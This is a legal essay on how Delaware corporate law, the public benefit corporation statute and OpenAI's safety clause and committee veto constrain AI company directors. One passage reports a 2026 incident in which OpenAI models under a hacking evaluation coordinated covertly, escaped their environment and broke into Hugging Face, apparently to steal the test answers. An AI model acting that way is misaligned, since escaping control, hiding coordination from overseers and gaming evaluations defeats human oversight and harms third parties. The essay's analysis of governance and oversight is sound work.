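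Finally, craigslist offered stockholders one new share for every five shares on which they gave the company a right of first refusal (the right to match any outside offer). Newmark and Buckmaster accepted and eBay didn't, which diluted eBay to 24.9%. That stake was deliberately too small to elect a director even without the staggered board, since eBay would have had 74.7 votes for its nominee against 75.1 for each of the majority's three.

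#### What the court struck down and upheld

Chandler judged each measure by a different standard, and the standard did a lot to decide the result.

Chandler upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule. Newmark and Buckmaster already controlled the board and gained no money from the change, so he asked only whether it had a rational business purpose. It did, because it kept a competitor from electing a director who would hear craigslist's confidential plans. Evidence at trial suggested that eBay's staff had already passed craigslist's financial statements to the people building Kijiji. eBay had also agreed to give up its veto over such changes if it chose to compete with craigslist.

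Chandler rejected the share offer and cancelled the new shares. Newmark and Buckmaster had approved the offer as directors and profited from it as stockholders, so they had to prove that it was entirely fair. The terms were less equal than they looked, because eBay would have had to give up its freedom to sell, whereas the two men's shares already carried a similar restriction in each other's favour.

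The poison pill brought craigslist's mission into the case. Because directors can use a pill to protect their own positions, Delaware courts apply a stricter test from a 1985 takeover case, *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*. The directors must show that they reasonably perceived a threat to the company and responded proportionately. Newmark and Buckmaster argued that the threat would come after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs and abandon craigslist's public-service culture for profit.

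Chandler rejected this on the facts. He found that Newmark and Buckmaster had made no serious attempt to prove that their culture was distinctive or raised profits, and that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. The pill also didn't suit its stated purpose, since the two directors could preserve the culture for as long as they held a majority, whoever owned eBay's shares.

Chandler also rejected it as a matter of law. He admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and so had taken on a duty to promote the company's value for its stockholders. He wrote, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He did not accept that a policy of deliberately not maximizing the company's economic value could justify the pill.

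It is easy to read too much into this passage, which worries people who run companies with missions. The judgment didn't require craigslist to charge for more listings, and eBay hadn't asked for that. Newmark and Buckmaster kept running the site as before, but they lost two measures that restricted eBay or diluted its stake. Chandler also remarked that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only stockholders affected. An AI company that has sold shares to outside investors has other stockholders who could object.

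### Spending on a mission for the stockholders' sake

Chandler still accepted that directors of an ordinary corporation may give to charity, pay employees more than necessary or promote a particular culture. He also accepted that, under the business judgment rule, a court won't question directors' rational view of how this helps stockholders. The benefit to other people "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", but directors need not show when or how much.

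The craigslist opinion contains the argument that Newmark and Buckmaster should have made. Free listings attracted a huge audience, which is why New York brokers and big-city employers gladly paid to advertise. Buckmaster testified that the company's success rested on its service mission, but the two directors did not support this with evidence or show that they had weighed it when they adopted the pill.

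An AI company can easily make the equivalent argument. Careful testing may reduce lawsuits, reassure business customers and help recruit researchers who wouldn't work for a reckless laboratory. A board that believes this can spend billions on safety and truthfully record its reasons. The business judgment rule protects the decision even if the board turns out to be wrong.

The argument fails when a director thinks a release would be wrong but would make money even in the long run. The company might be able to pass the harm on to strangers, or the danger might be so remote that no investor would pay to avoid it. The director could invent a commercial reason, but that would be dishonest, and emails might contradict it in court. An ordinary corporation gives this director very little legal protection. Founders write mission clauses for cases like this, in which the mission costs stockholders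 money.

### What a certificate can change

Founders may hope to solve this by writing the mission into the certificate of incorporation. Section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law lets a certificate define and limit the powers of the company, its directors and its stockholders, as long as the terms "are not contrary to the laws of this State". Not For Private Gain quoted this section to the two attorneys general in May 2025.

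A certificate can confine a company to one line of business, or require a special vote before the company sells a product. But it is doubtful that a certificate can require the directors of an ordinary corporation to put humanity ahead of the stockholders, because Delaware judges treat loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders as part of the law that a certificate must not contradict. The legislature has allowed narrow exceptions, such as section 122(17), which lets a company give up its claim to specified business opportunities so that a director can pursue them elsewhere. Such an exception would hardly be necessary if a certificate could remove the duty of loyalty altogether.

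Arguably, an ordinary corporation's charter can also rank a mission first. Section 102(b)(1) is broadly worded and doesn't expressly ban such a clause, and stockholders who buy shares under one know its terms. The existence of the PBC form doesn't show that ordinary corporations lack this freedom, since section 368 provides that the PBC rules don't affect the law for other companies. But a founder who relied on this argument would risk an expensive test case, while adopting the PBC form costs only a filing fee.

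Section 102(b)(7) lets a corporation include a clause in its certificate that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, such as approving a disastrous product after too little study. Delaware enacted the section in 1986, a year after its Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving a merger hastily, and most large Delaware companies have such a clause. The clause can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gains, and courts can still order directors to act or refrain from acting.

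This protection has a limit that matters to a mission-driven board. Directors pay nothing for carelessness, even if it costs the stockholders $10 billion, but the clause doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith. A director who knowingly sacrifices the same amount to a purpose that an ordinary corporation may not pursue could face a claim of either.

### The public benefit corporation statute

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 with a short addition to its corporation law. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC follows the usual corporate rules except where the new sections differ. Stockholders still elect the board, and the business judgment rule and section 102(b)(7) still apply.

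#### The stated benefit

Section 362 requires the certificate to name one or more specific public benefits. It defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Examples in the statute include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects.

The standard for a specific public benefit is low. A company could promise better public libraries or less river pollution, and no official has to approve the choice. Anthropic's stated benefit, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, easily qualifies. But its wording is imprecise, even though the benefit must be "specific." One director could read it as a reason to stay at the frontier so that careful people lead it, another could read it as a reason to stop, and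 both would be pursuing the benefit in the certificate.

#### The three-way balance

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code provides that directors of a public benefit corporation "shall" balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the stated public benefit. The word "shall" makes this a duty and not just a permission, but the section gives no weights and no rule for breaking ties.

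Section 365(b) then makes the duty easy to meet. The law treats a director as having satisfied it if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Someone challenging an informed, disinterested decision must therefore show that no sensible person would approve it, and showing that nearly all sensible people would have decided differently isn't enough.

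A decision is informed if the directors looked at the relevant facts. A board that released a model without asking for the safety results could fail this requirement, regardless of the decision's merits. Directors are disinterested if they have no personal conflict. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock doesn't create a conflict by itself, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. An executive with several billion dollars in shares can therefore vote for a lucrative release and still count as disinterested. This rule is sensible for a start-up, where nearly every director owns stock, but it excludes the most obvious financial pressure on the people doing the balancing.

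Under section 365(c), a director's failure to meet the balancing requirement is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of section 102(b)(7), as long as the director had no conflict of interest and the certificate doesn't provide otherwise. The usual clause protecting directors from damages, if the company has one, therefore covers such a failure. Before 2020, the rule applied only if a PBC wrote it into its certificate, but it now applies by default.

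Founders who want to bind their successors could use the words "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides" to make a failure to balance count as disloyalty, which would expose directors to personal liability. Few people would want to serve on that board, and a stockholder could also use the threat of liability against directors who gave too much to the mission.

#### No duty to the public

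Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. For Anthropic, this excludes nearly everyone in the world. People injured by a model may still have an ordinary claim for negligence or over a defective product, but they can't sue the directors for balancing competing interests badly.

If everyone whom advanced AI might affect could sue over every release, AI companies would be hard to run, and judges would end up making their management decisions. But the people whose interests the board must balance cannot challenge in court whether it has weighed those interests honestly.

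Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on the public benefit objectives its board has set, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, and how the company has done against them. The report does not have to be public or have an outside auditor, unless the company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws require either.

### Who can sue, and how much stock it takes

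Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At a company as large as the leading AI laboratories, 2% of the shares would be worth far more than $2 million.

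| Company | Value | Stock needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted PBC | $500 billion | 2%, or about $10 billion |
| Anthropic before listing, May 2026 | $965 billion | 2%, or about $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at its offer price, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $2 million, or 24,097 shares |

The $965 billion comes from a funding round reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The offer price was $83 a share, according to ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026), and Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. Dividing $2 million by $83 gives just over 24,096 shares, so a plaintiff would need 24,097. If the price doubled, 12,049 would do. (The dollar figures for the unlisted companies are approximate, because the 2% counts shares and different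 classes of share may be worth different amounts.)

Before Anthropic listed, only a few very large investors could have met the threshold alone. Since the listing, $2 million of stock is enough, which is about one part in 750,000 of the company at the offer price. A wealthy individual, a small foundation, or several hundred employees or members of the public acting together could hold that much. The 2% rule still applies to OpenAI Group PBC because it is not listed. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each meet it with roughly a quarter of the shares, but an employee with $50 million of stock does not.

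Most such suits would be derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. Besides meeting the threshold, the plaintiff in a derivative suit must have owned stock at the time of the challenged decision, under section 327. So a campaign group can't wait for a bad release and then buy stock in order to sue over it. But as the two sections are worded, it could own a few shares beforehand and buy the rest of the $2 million in stock before filing.

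The threshold may also prevent Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from suing over the balance it exists to protect, unless the trust's Class T shares make up at least 2% of all shares outstanding. The trust elects directors through these shares, which carry no economic rights and don't trade. It can still remove directors, which is probably the more useful power.

Section 367 covers only suits to enforce directors' balancing duty. A stockholder who accuses a director of secretly dealing with a rival is enforcing the ordinary duty of loyalty, and needs only one share to sue.

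### The record in court

According to Not For Private Gain, no reported case had enforced a PBC's public benefit purpose by May 2025, nearly twelve years after the statute took effect. Latsonas observed in 2026 that Delaware's courts had yet to define a proper balance, which suggests that little has changed since.

An empty record is weak evidence about how a court would rule. Most PBCs are small private companies, in which an unhappy 2% stockholder often knows the founders and can complain to them directly. The listed PBCs that Ortutay names include the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, whose stated benefits have seldom conflicted sharply with their sales. The record is better evidence about deterrence, because directors who ask their lawyers will learn that no reported case shows any consequence for a board that neglected the public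 benefit.

Even a successful plaintiff might not get much. Damages would normally be unavailable, and in a derivative suit they would go to the company anyway. The useful remedy is a court order. To win one, the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge to overrule an informed board on a question about AI safety, under a standard designed to prevent judges from doing so.

### Toothless, or useful to willing directors

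Not For Private Gain called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", citing the lack of cases and the fact that only significant stockholders can sue. The letter added that electing the directors wouldn't solve the problem. If OpenAI's nonprofit fired PBC directors for choosing profit over the mission, their replacements would have the same duty to balance competing interests and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

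The point about significant stockholders is strong for an unlisted company but much weaker after a listing. The argument about replacements is weaker than it looks, because the lenient test protects directors who lean towards the mission as well as those who lean towards profit. New directors who wanted to delay a dangerous model would rarely have to fear that their duty to balance interests forbade it, but the letter is right that they wouldn't have to delay it. Its remedy was to write a primary duty to the mission into the certificate. Nobody knows whether a clause that put the mission first in every decision would be compatible with section 365(a), which requires directors to balance the stockholders' interests too. OpenAI's eventual clause avoids most of this problem by covering only safety and security issues.

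*Public Benefit and Private Profit*, by the law professor Darryll Jones, raises a doubt about investors more than courts, using OpenAI's history before the restructuring as a case study. New investors insisted on removing the profit cap, even though investors might never have reached it. Jones concludes that investors "will not accept even theoretical limitations in their pursuit of profit", and expects their self-interest to prevail well before profit and the public good directly conflict.

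This is one unusual case, since few businesses need so much capital so quickly. Jones also understates the statute when he writes that a PBC's investors need only consider the public good while mainly pursuing profit. Section 365 places the duty on directors and requires them to balance the public good with profit, not merely consider it. But this correction doesn't answer his main point, because investors who dislike how a board strikes that balance can decline to fund the company. Jones doesn't want to abolish the PBC form, and still thinks it is worthwhile to encourage investors to aim higher than the legal minimum.

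The case for the PBC is that it gives directors who already want to serve the mission more freedom to do so, and the craigslist dispute shows roughly how much. If craigslist had been a PBC with free community listings as its stated benefit, Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended their policy openly, and Chandler's objection to a company that didn't try to maximize its value would have lost most of its force. But a PBC board has no extra freedom to mistreat a stockholder. Newmark and Buckmaster would probably still have lost on the share offer, because it enriched them at eBay's expense, and the finding that they adopted the pill out of resentment would have hurt them in any kind of company.

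That protection is useful even if nobody sues, because boards take legal advice. In an ordinary corporation, a cautious lawyer will tell directors to find a commercial reason for an expensive delay, and if they can't find one, they may drop the idea. In a PBC, the lawyer can tell them to record their real reasons. The form therefore matters most when directors want to pursue the mission but worry about the legal risk, and it changes very little if they don't care about the mission.

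### What Anthropic tells its investors

A PBC must identify itself as one in the heading of its certificate of incorporation, on any stock certificates it issues, and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. This disclosure weakens the argument, which Chandler found persuasive in eBay's favour, that someone who invests in a for-profit corporation can expect the directors to promote its value.

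The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses more than the statute requires. It describes the company's governance as "novel", sets out the three-way balance, and explains that the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the general vote while the trust elects most of the board. It also refers readers to a group of risk factors about the governance structure. Buyers therefore have notice that the board may weigh humanity's interests against their returns, which would weaken any later complaint that it had done so.

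A risk disclosure protects the company from investors who feel misled, but it gives the public no promise to rely on. In a passage of the filing that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic says it will "strive to help bring humanity safely" into an era of transformative AI. Courts seldom treat a company's statement that it will strive for something as a binding commitment. Experts told Ortutay that the filing leaves Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, which is consistent with a statute that lets the board choose its own measure.

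Zvi Mowshowitz went through the filing in detail and thought it sounded too much like an ordinary company's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He also read the company as unwilling to slow the development of frontier models except as part of an industry-wide effort. This is one reader's judgment, and a company selling shares has reason to sound normal. The omission could still matter later, because a board that had plainly warned investors it might give up billions for safety would find it easier to do so and would have more trouble justifying never doing so.

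### Withholding the $10 billion model

In Decision A, the directors of an ordinary corporation would probably defeat the investors' suit if they had recorded commercial reasons for withholding the model. The business judgment rule would initially protect them because, unlike craigslist's directors with their poison pill, they haven't blocked a buyer or issued themselves shares. The investors would have to prove bad faith or a conflict of interest. If the directors had recorded humanity's safety as their only reason in the board minutes, their position would be close to the policy that Chandler refused to accept, and the investors could argue that they had knowingly disregarded their duty.

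In a PBC with a suitable stated benefit, the same minute would be a good defence. The directors should also record the $10 billion, since the stockholders' interests are among those they must balance. They should show that they studied the test results and that none of them had a stake in a competitor. The investors would then have to argue that no person of sound judgment would hold back a model that its makers considered too dangerous. Anthropic's investors could easily assemble $2 million of stock to bring the case, but they would very probably lose.

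The protection would not cover a board that shelved every profitable model for years without considering the stockholders, because a PBC's default duties require directors to include stockholders' interests in the balance. OpenAI's old operating agreement would have allowed even that, because it disclaimed any obligation to make a profit.

### Releasing a model against safety advice

After the release in Decision B, stockholders of an ordinary corporation have little to complain about unless something goes wrong. If it does, they can try to sue over the company's losses, arguing that the board failed to oversee a critical risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because they seemed to have no board-level system for monitoring food safety.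 The case gives every AI company a reason to bring safety reports to its board, but it doesn't help stockholders much against directors who received the report, discussed it and took the risk.

The directors of a PBC owe a duty that covers this decision, and they will usually have met it. They read the recommendation, so they were informed. Owning shares doesn't give them a conflict of interest. Some sensible people would agree that losing the lead to a less careful rival is worse than releasing early, and section 365(b) requires no more than that. The result could change if the directors had skipped the report, if one of them had a private deal that depended on the release date, or if the tests had shown a danger so plain that no sensible person would have gone ahead.

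A safety-minded holder of 24,097 Anthropic shares could at least bring the case without the agreement of the trust, the founders or any other investor, if the holder owned stock when the board decided. Filing in time would be a serious problem, because outsiders seldom learn of an internal recommendation before a launch. After the launch, a court could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. An order would come too late if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

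## OpenAI's rule that safety decisions may not weigh stockholders' profit

OpenAI Group PBC must balance the same kinds of interests as Anthropic in most of its decisions. On safety, however, its certificate requires directors to consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required this clause before they allowed the October 2025 restructuring. No court has yet decided whether the clause is valid.

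### What directors may consider

According to Not For Private Gain, the clause is in Article III of the certificate. Under the terms described in paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", not the stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest".

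The words "any other interest" exclude more than profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but in a safety decision, OpenAI's directors may consider customers and employees only as part of humanity. They may not consider Microsoft's interests, whether as a stockholder or as a supplier of computing power.

Directors can still consider money as a means to the mission. A director might reason that OpenAI needs revenue to train its next model, and needs that model to keep a less careful company from taking the lead. That argument is about the mission, and the clause's wording doesn't forbid it. The clause does forbid arguing that a delay would cost the stockholders too much. In practice, a judge might have to decide which reason actually motivated a director.

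In May 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a certificate that put the mission above all else, as the LLC agreement had. The attorneys general obtained a rule that covers fewer decisions than the old agreement did but is stricter about those it covers.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Investors' returns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's LLC agreement, until October 2025 | All | Managers could consider them, but the mission took precedence |
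| Ordinary PBC balance | All | Directors must weigh them with the other interests |
| Mission-only clause | Safety and security | Directors may not consider them |

Under the LLC agreement, managers choosing between two equally safe launch plans could pick the more profitable one. Read literally, the mission-only clause forbids even that, though it is hard to imagine anyone suing over it. It matters more that the mission has lost its priority outside safety, where the company now only has to balance it against other interests. OpenAI describes this ordinary rule on its structure page, writing that the PBC must "consider the broader interests of all stakeholders" so that mission and commercial success "advance together".

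### Which decisions count as safety

OpenAI has not published a full definition of "safety and security issues". Under the memorandum, the term includes everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The committee can therefore bring a decision under the rule by taking it up. If the committee never hears of a decision, the PBC's directors have to recognise the safety issue themselves, and a lucrative proposal gives them a reason not to.

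Releasing a powerful new model is plainly a safety decision, and so is setting the budget for protecting the model's weights from theft. A military contract is harder to classify. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon, and to publish the contract language that defines the committee's remit.

It is odd that the PBC's certificate mentions the SSC, because the committee belongs to a different corporation, a charity, and its members already owe their duties to the mission as directors of that charity. But most of them also sit on the PBC's board, where they normally have to balance the mission against profit. The clause removes this conflict for safety decisions, since both roles now require the same thing. The conflict remains for other decisions, such as pricing.

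### Whether the clause is valid

The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law. That section puts a corporation's board in charge of its business, except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate may transfer the board's powers and duties to someone else.

The argument for the clause is that if a certificate can remove a decision from the directors entirely, it should also be able to take the milder step of leaving the decision with them and restricting the reasons they may act on. The restriction is in a public filing, so anyone can read it before buying shares.

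Section 141(a) deals with who manages a company and how far their authority goes, so it gives weak support to a rule about the reasons for their decisions. A rule about whose interests directors may serve looks more like a change to their duty of loyalty, and a certificate can't contain terms contrary to Delaware law. For a PBC the contrary law is explicit, since section 365(a) provides that directors "shall" balance the stockholders' interests with the others. The PBC sections prevail where they differ from general corporate law, so section 141(a) is a weak basis for avoiding section 365(a). The drafters of section 365 also knew how to allow exceptions, since the part on directors' liability applies unless the certificate provides otherwise, but they included no such words in the balancing requirement.

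The best reply is that section 365(a) governs how directors manage the business as a whole. OpenAI's directors weigh stockholders' interests in most decisions. The certificate settles in advance how to balance those interests against safety, much as a board might adopt a standing policy that safety comes first. The comparison is imperfect because a board can revisit its policy if the cost turns out to be enormous, while the clause forbids directors from considering the cost at all.

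A Delaware judge would probably try to uphold the clause because the investors had notice, two attorneys general had demanded it, and striking it down would undo a bargain in which a charity gave up much of its control. But none of this binds a court, and a challenger could make a respectable argument from the text of the PBC statute.

Whether the clause is valid matters more for future decisions than for past ones. If a court struck the clause down, it would judge the directors' past decisions by the ordinary balancing test, which almost any informed and disinterested decision passes. But from then on, directors would have to weigh profit against safety.

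### The committee's veto

The clause restricts the reasons for a decision but doesn't give anyone the power to stop one. The SSC, which existed before the clause, has that power. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

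Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the memorandum preserve this power and make it more precise. The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its authority covers model development as well as deployment. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get.

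Outsiders can't tell how wide the approval right is. The memorandum ties it to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring and to a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the consent nor the contract.

The parties needed a contract because Kolter sits on the committee but is not a director of the PBC. Under Delaware law, a committee that exercises a board's powers must consist of that corporation's directors. The PBC therefore had to promise to obtain the approval of another corporation's committee. Until recently, it was doubtful that a Delaware company could make such a promise.

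#### Moelis and section 122(18)

The doubt came from a dispute at Moelis & Company, an investment bank. (Delaware's attorney general hired the same bank to advise on OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).) When the bank sold shares to the public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of decision. These covered almost everything important that a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued.

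In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery held these consent rights invalid in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Section 141(a) allows limits on the board's authority only in the statute or the certificate, but Ken Moelis had put his in a private contract. Laster thought the bank could have lawfully achieved most of the same result by writing the rights into its certificate, for example as terms of a special class of shares.

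Many companies had similar agreements with founders or large investors, and the legislature passed section 122(18) within months. The section, in force since 1 August 2024, lets a corporation contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, or to require approval from other people or bodies before it acts. The corporation must receive some consideration in return, in an amount its board approves. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. It treated the consent rights as voidable at most, so a delay of years could defeat the claim. It did not decide whether the rights had violated section 141(a).

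The SSC's approval right fits section 122(18) well because the nonprofit is a stockholder, the committee is a body whose approval a contract may require, and the parties made the arrangement after the section took effect. But a contract under the section is unenforceable if it conflicts with the certificate or if its terms would be unlawful in a certificate. A certificate may give someone other than the board a say over specified decisions, so a veto should meet that condition. An investor could still object that this veto makes the PBC follow people who are forbidden to consider stockholders, and the court would then again face the problem under section 365(a).

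The new section also leaves directors' fiduciary duties in place. If the PBC's directors believed that obeying the committee would ruin the company, they might break the contract and defend themselves in court. The nonprofit could seek a court order enforcing its right, and could replace the directors.

### The OpenAI Charter since October 2025

The investors' agreements of 2019 had made the OpenAI Charter part of a contract. California and Delaware give different accounts of the commitment that replaced them. California's memorandum commits the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which it calls a description of the principles that the company will use to pursue the mission. The company could meet that commitment by keeping the Charter on its website. The Delaware Department of Justice described a more active commitment, under which the PBC uses those principles to carry out the mission. Not For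 Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions".

The certificate still omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. The mission-only clause may give that promise some indirect force. The reason given in the Charter is that a race could leave no time for safety precautions, so whether to honour the promise looks like a safety issue. If so, directors can't refuse on the ground that stopping would destroy the value of the shares. They could refuse if they sincerely thought that the rival was careless, or that humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead.

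As of September 2026, the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise, but Not For Private Gain found little public evidence of how the company regarded it. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain what it had done to prepare in case the promise applied.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback from the company.

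Kolter's testimony is sworn and describes specific acts, so it is better evidence than a policy document. But he didn't identify the models or explain what worried the committee, at least in the passages that Not For Private Gain reproduces. The committee had existed for more than a year before the restructuring, so some of the delays may predate the mission-only clause. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

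Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, made the nonprofit sound less involved when he testified at the same trial. He called the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That was a reasonable answer to the question he was asked, which was whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, but it is a strange description of the body whose committee can halt a release.

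### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested the arrangement more severely. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a closed environment, and had switched off their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented".

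The decisions people made before the attack on Hugging Face are what matter for the mission-only clause. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the agents. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed.

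Whether to stop a test of a dangerous model is a safety issue on any sensible reading, so Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only requirement as "potentially noncompliant". That rating goes a little beyond the evidence. The clause binds directors, but on-call staff kept the evaluation running. No public document shows that anyone continued it to benefit stockholders, and the staff may have misjudged an alert without thinking about money.

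The incident is better evidence of a gap in oversight. The SSC's most concrete power is to halt a release, but one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch meeting would have brought it before the committee. The SSC's authority also covers development, so it could have ordered the tests to stop if it had known about the June alert, but it is not public whether anyone told it.

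#### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI's replies mostly concern what happened afterwards. A spokesperson told Fortune (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026) that the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" and would publish a technical report. It published the report on 26 August. OpenAI also wrote that it had imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and was regularly briefing the committee on them. Accepting slower research for the sake of security is roughly what the clause requires, but an ordinary company whose models had just broken into another business might have done the same to avoid lawsuits.

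In August OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, its next model, after concluding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe enough to release. The existing version, from April 2025, didn't mention that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a PBC, or that the SSC could require precautions beyond the thresholds.

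OpenAI released Astra in early September. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the news site TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) noted that the committee had the final say on such releases, but that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

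#### Part-time directors and their sources of information

Not For Private Gain argued that a few part-time directors can't supervise safety at a company of OpenAI's size without staff. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them do this. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it had announced worked on grants and general operations.

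The nonprofit has the means to fix this. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the PBC must give it the staff, technology and other support that it reasonably needs for the mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks analysts, the likeliest explanation is that the board hasn't insisted on them. (The support agreement is unpublished, and the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about.)

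The committee did gain an expert in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the SSC and the nonprofit's board. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk from a loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A director with those beliefs who considers only the mission could easily vote to stop a very profitable model. Christiano also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't yet meet that standard, because its contract is unpublished and its delays are unexplained.

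Any committee of outsiders depends on what employees tell it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two advisory bodies, they denied leaking to the press or dealing improperly with outside organisations, and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, but if the warning is right, the committee may hear less about the next alert than it would have before the dismissals.

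The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. It did so on 16 November, when it began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Such assessors could help the committee with its staff shortage if their findings reach it promptly.

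### Withholding the $10 billion model

In Decision A, OpenAI's directors have a stronger and more unusual position than those of an ordinary PBC. An ordinary PBC's directors should record the $10 billion in their minutes to show that they weighed it. But if OpenAI's directors hold back the model because it is dangerous, the certificate requires them to ignore what the delay costs investors.

Investors with enough stock to sue would have to challenge the clause itself, using section 365(a). Even if that challenge succeeded, the directors could rely on the lenient balancing test and would very probably win.

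A careful lawyer might want the minutes to record that the board would have reached the same decision even if it had weighed the stockholders' profit. But the directors could truthfully record this only if they had considered that profit, which the rule forbids. They could avoid the problem by leaving the decision to the SSC, whose members act for the nonprofit when they refuse approval. The PBC's directors could then defend themselves by pointing to a contract that Delaware law allows.

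### Releasing a model against safety advice

The clause could change the result in Decision B. Directors of an ordinary PBC who release a model early because they fear a competitor have almost certainly met their duty. At OpenAI, it matters why they feared the competitor. Directors who thought a reckless company would otherwise lead the field considered the mission, but those who thought OpenAI would lose customers and its shares would fall broke the rule, however well informed they were.

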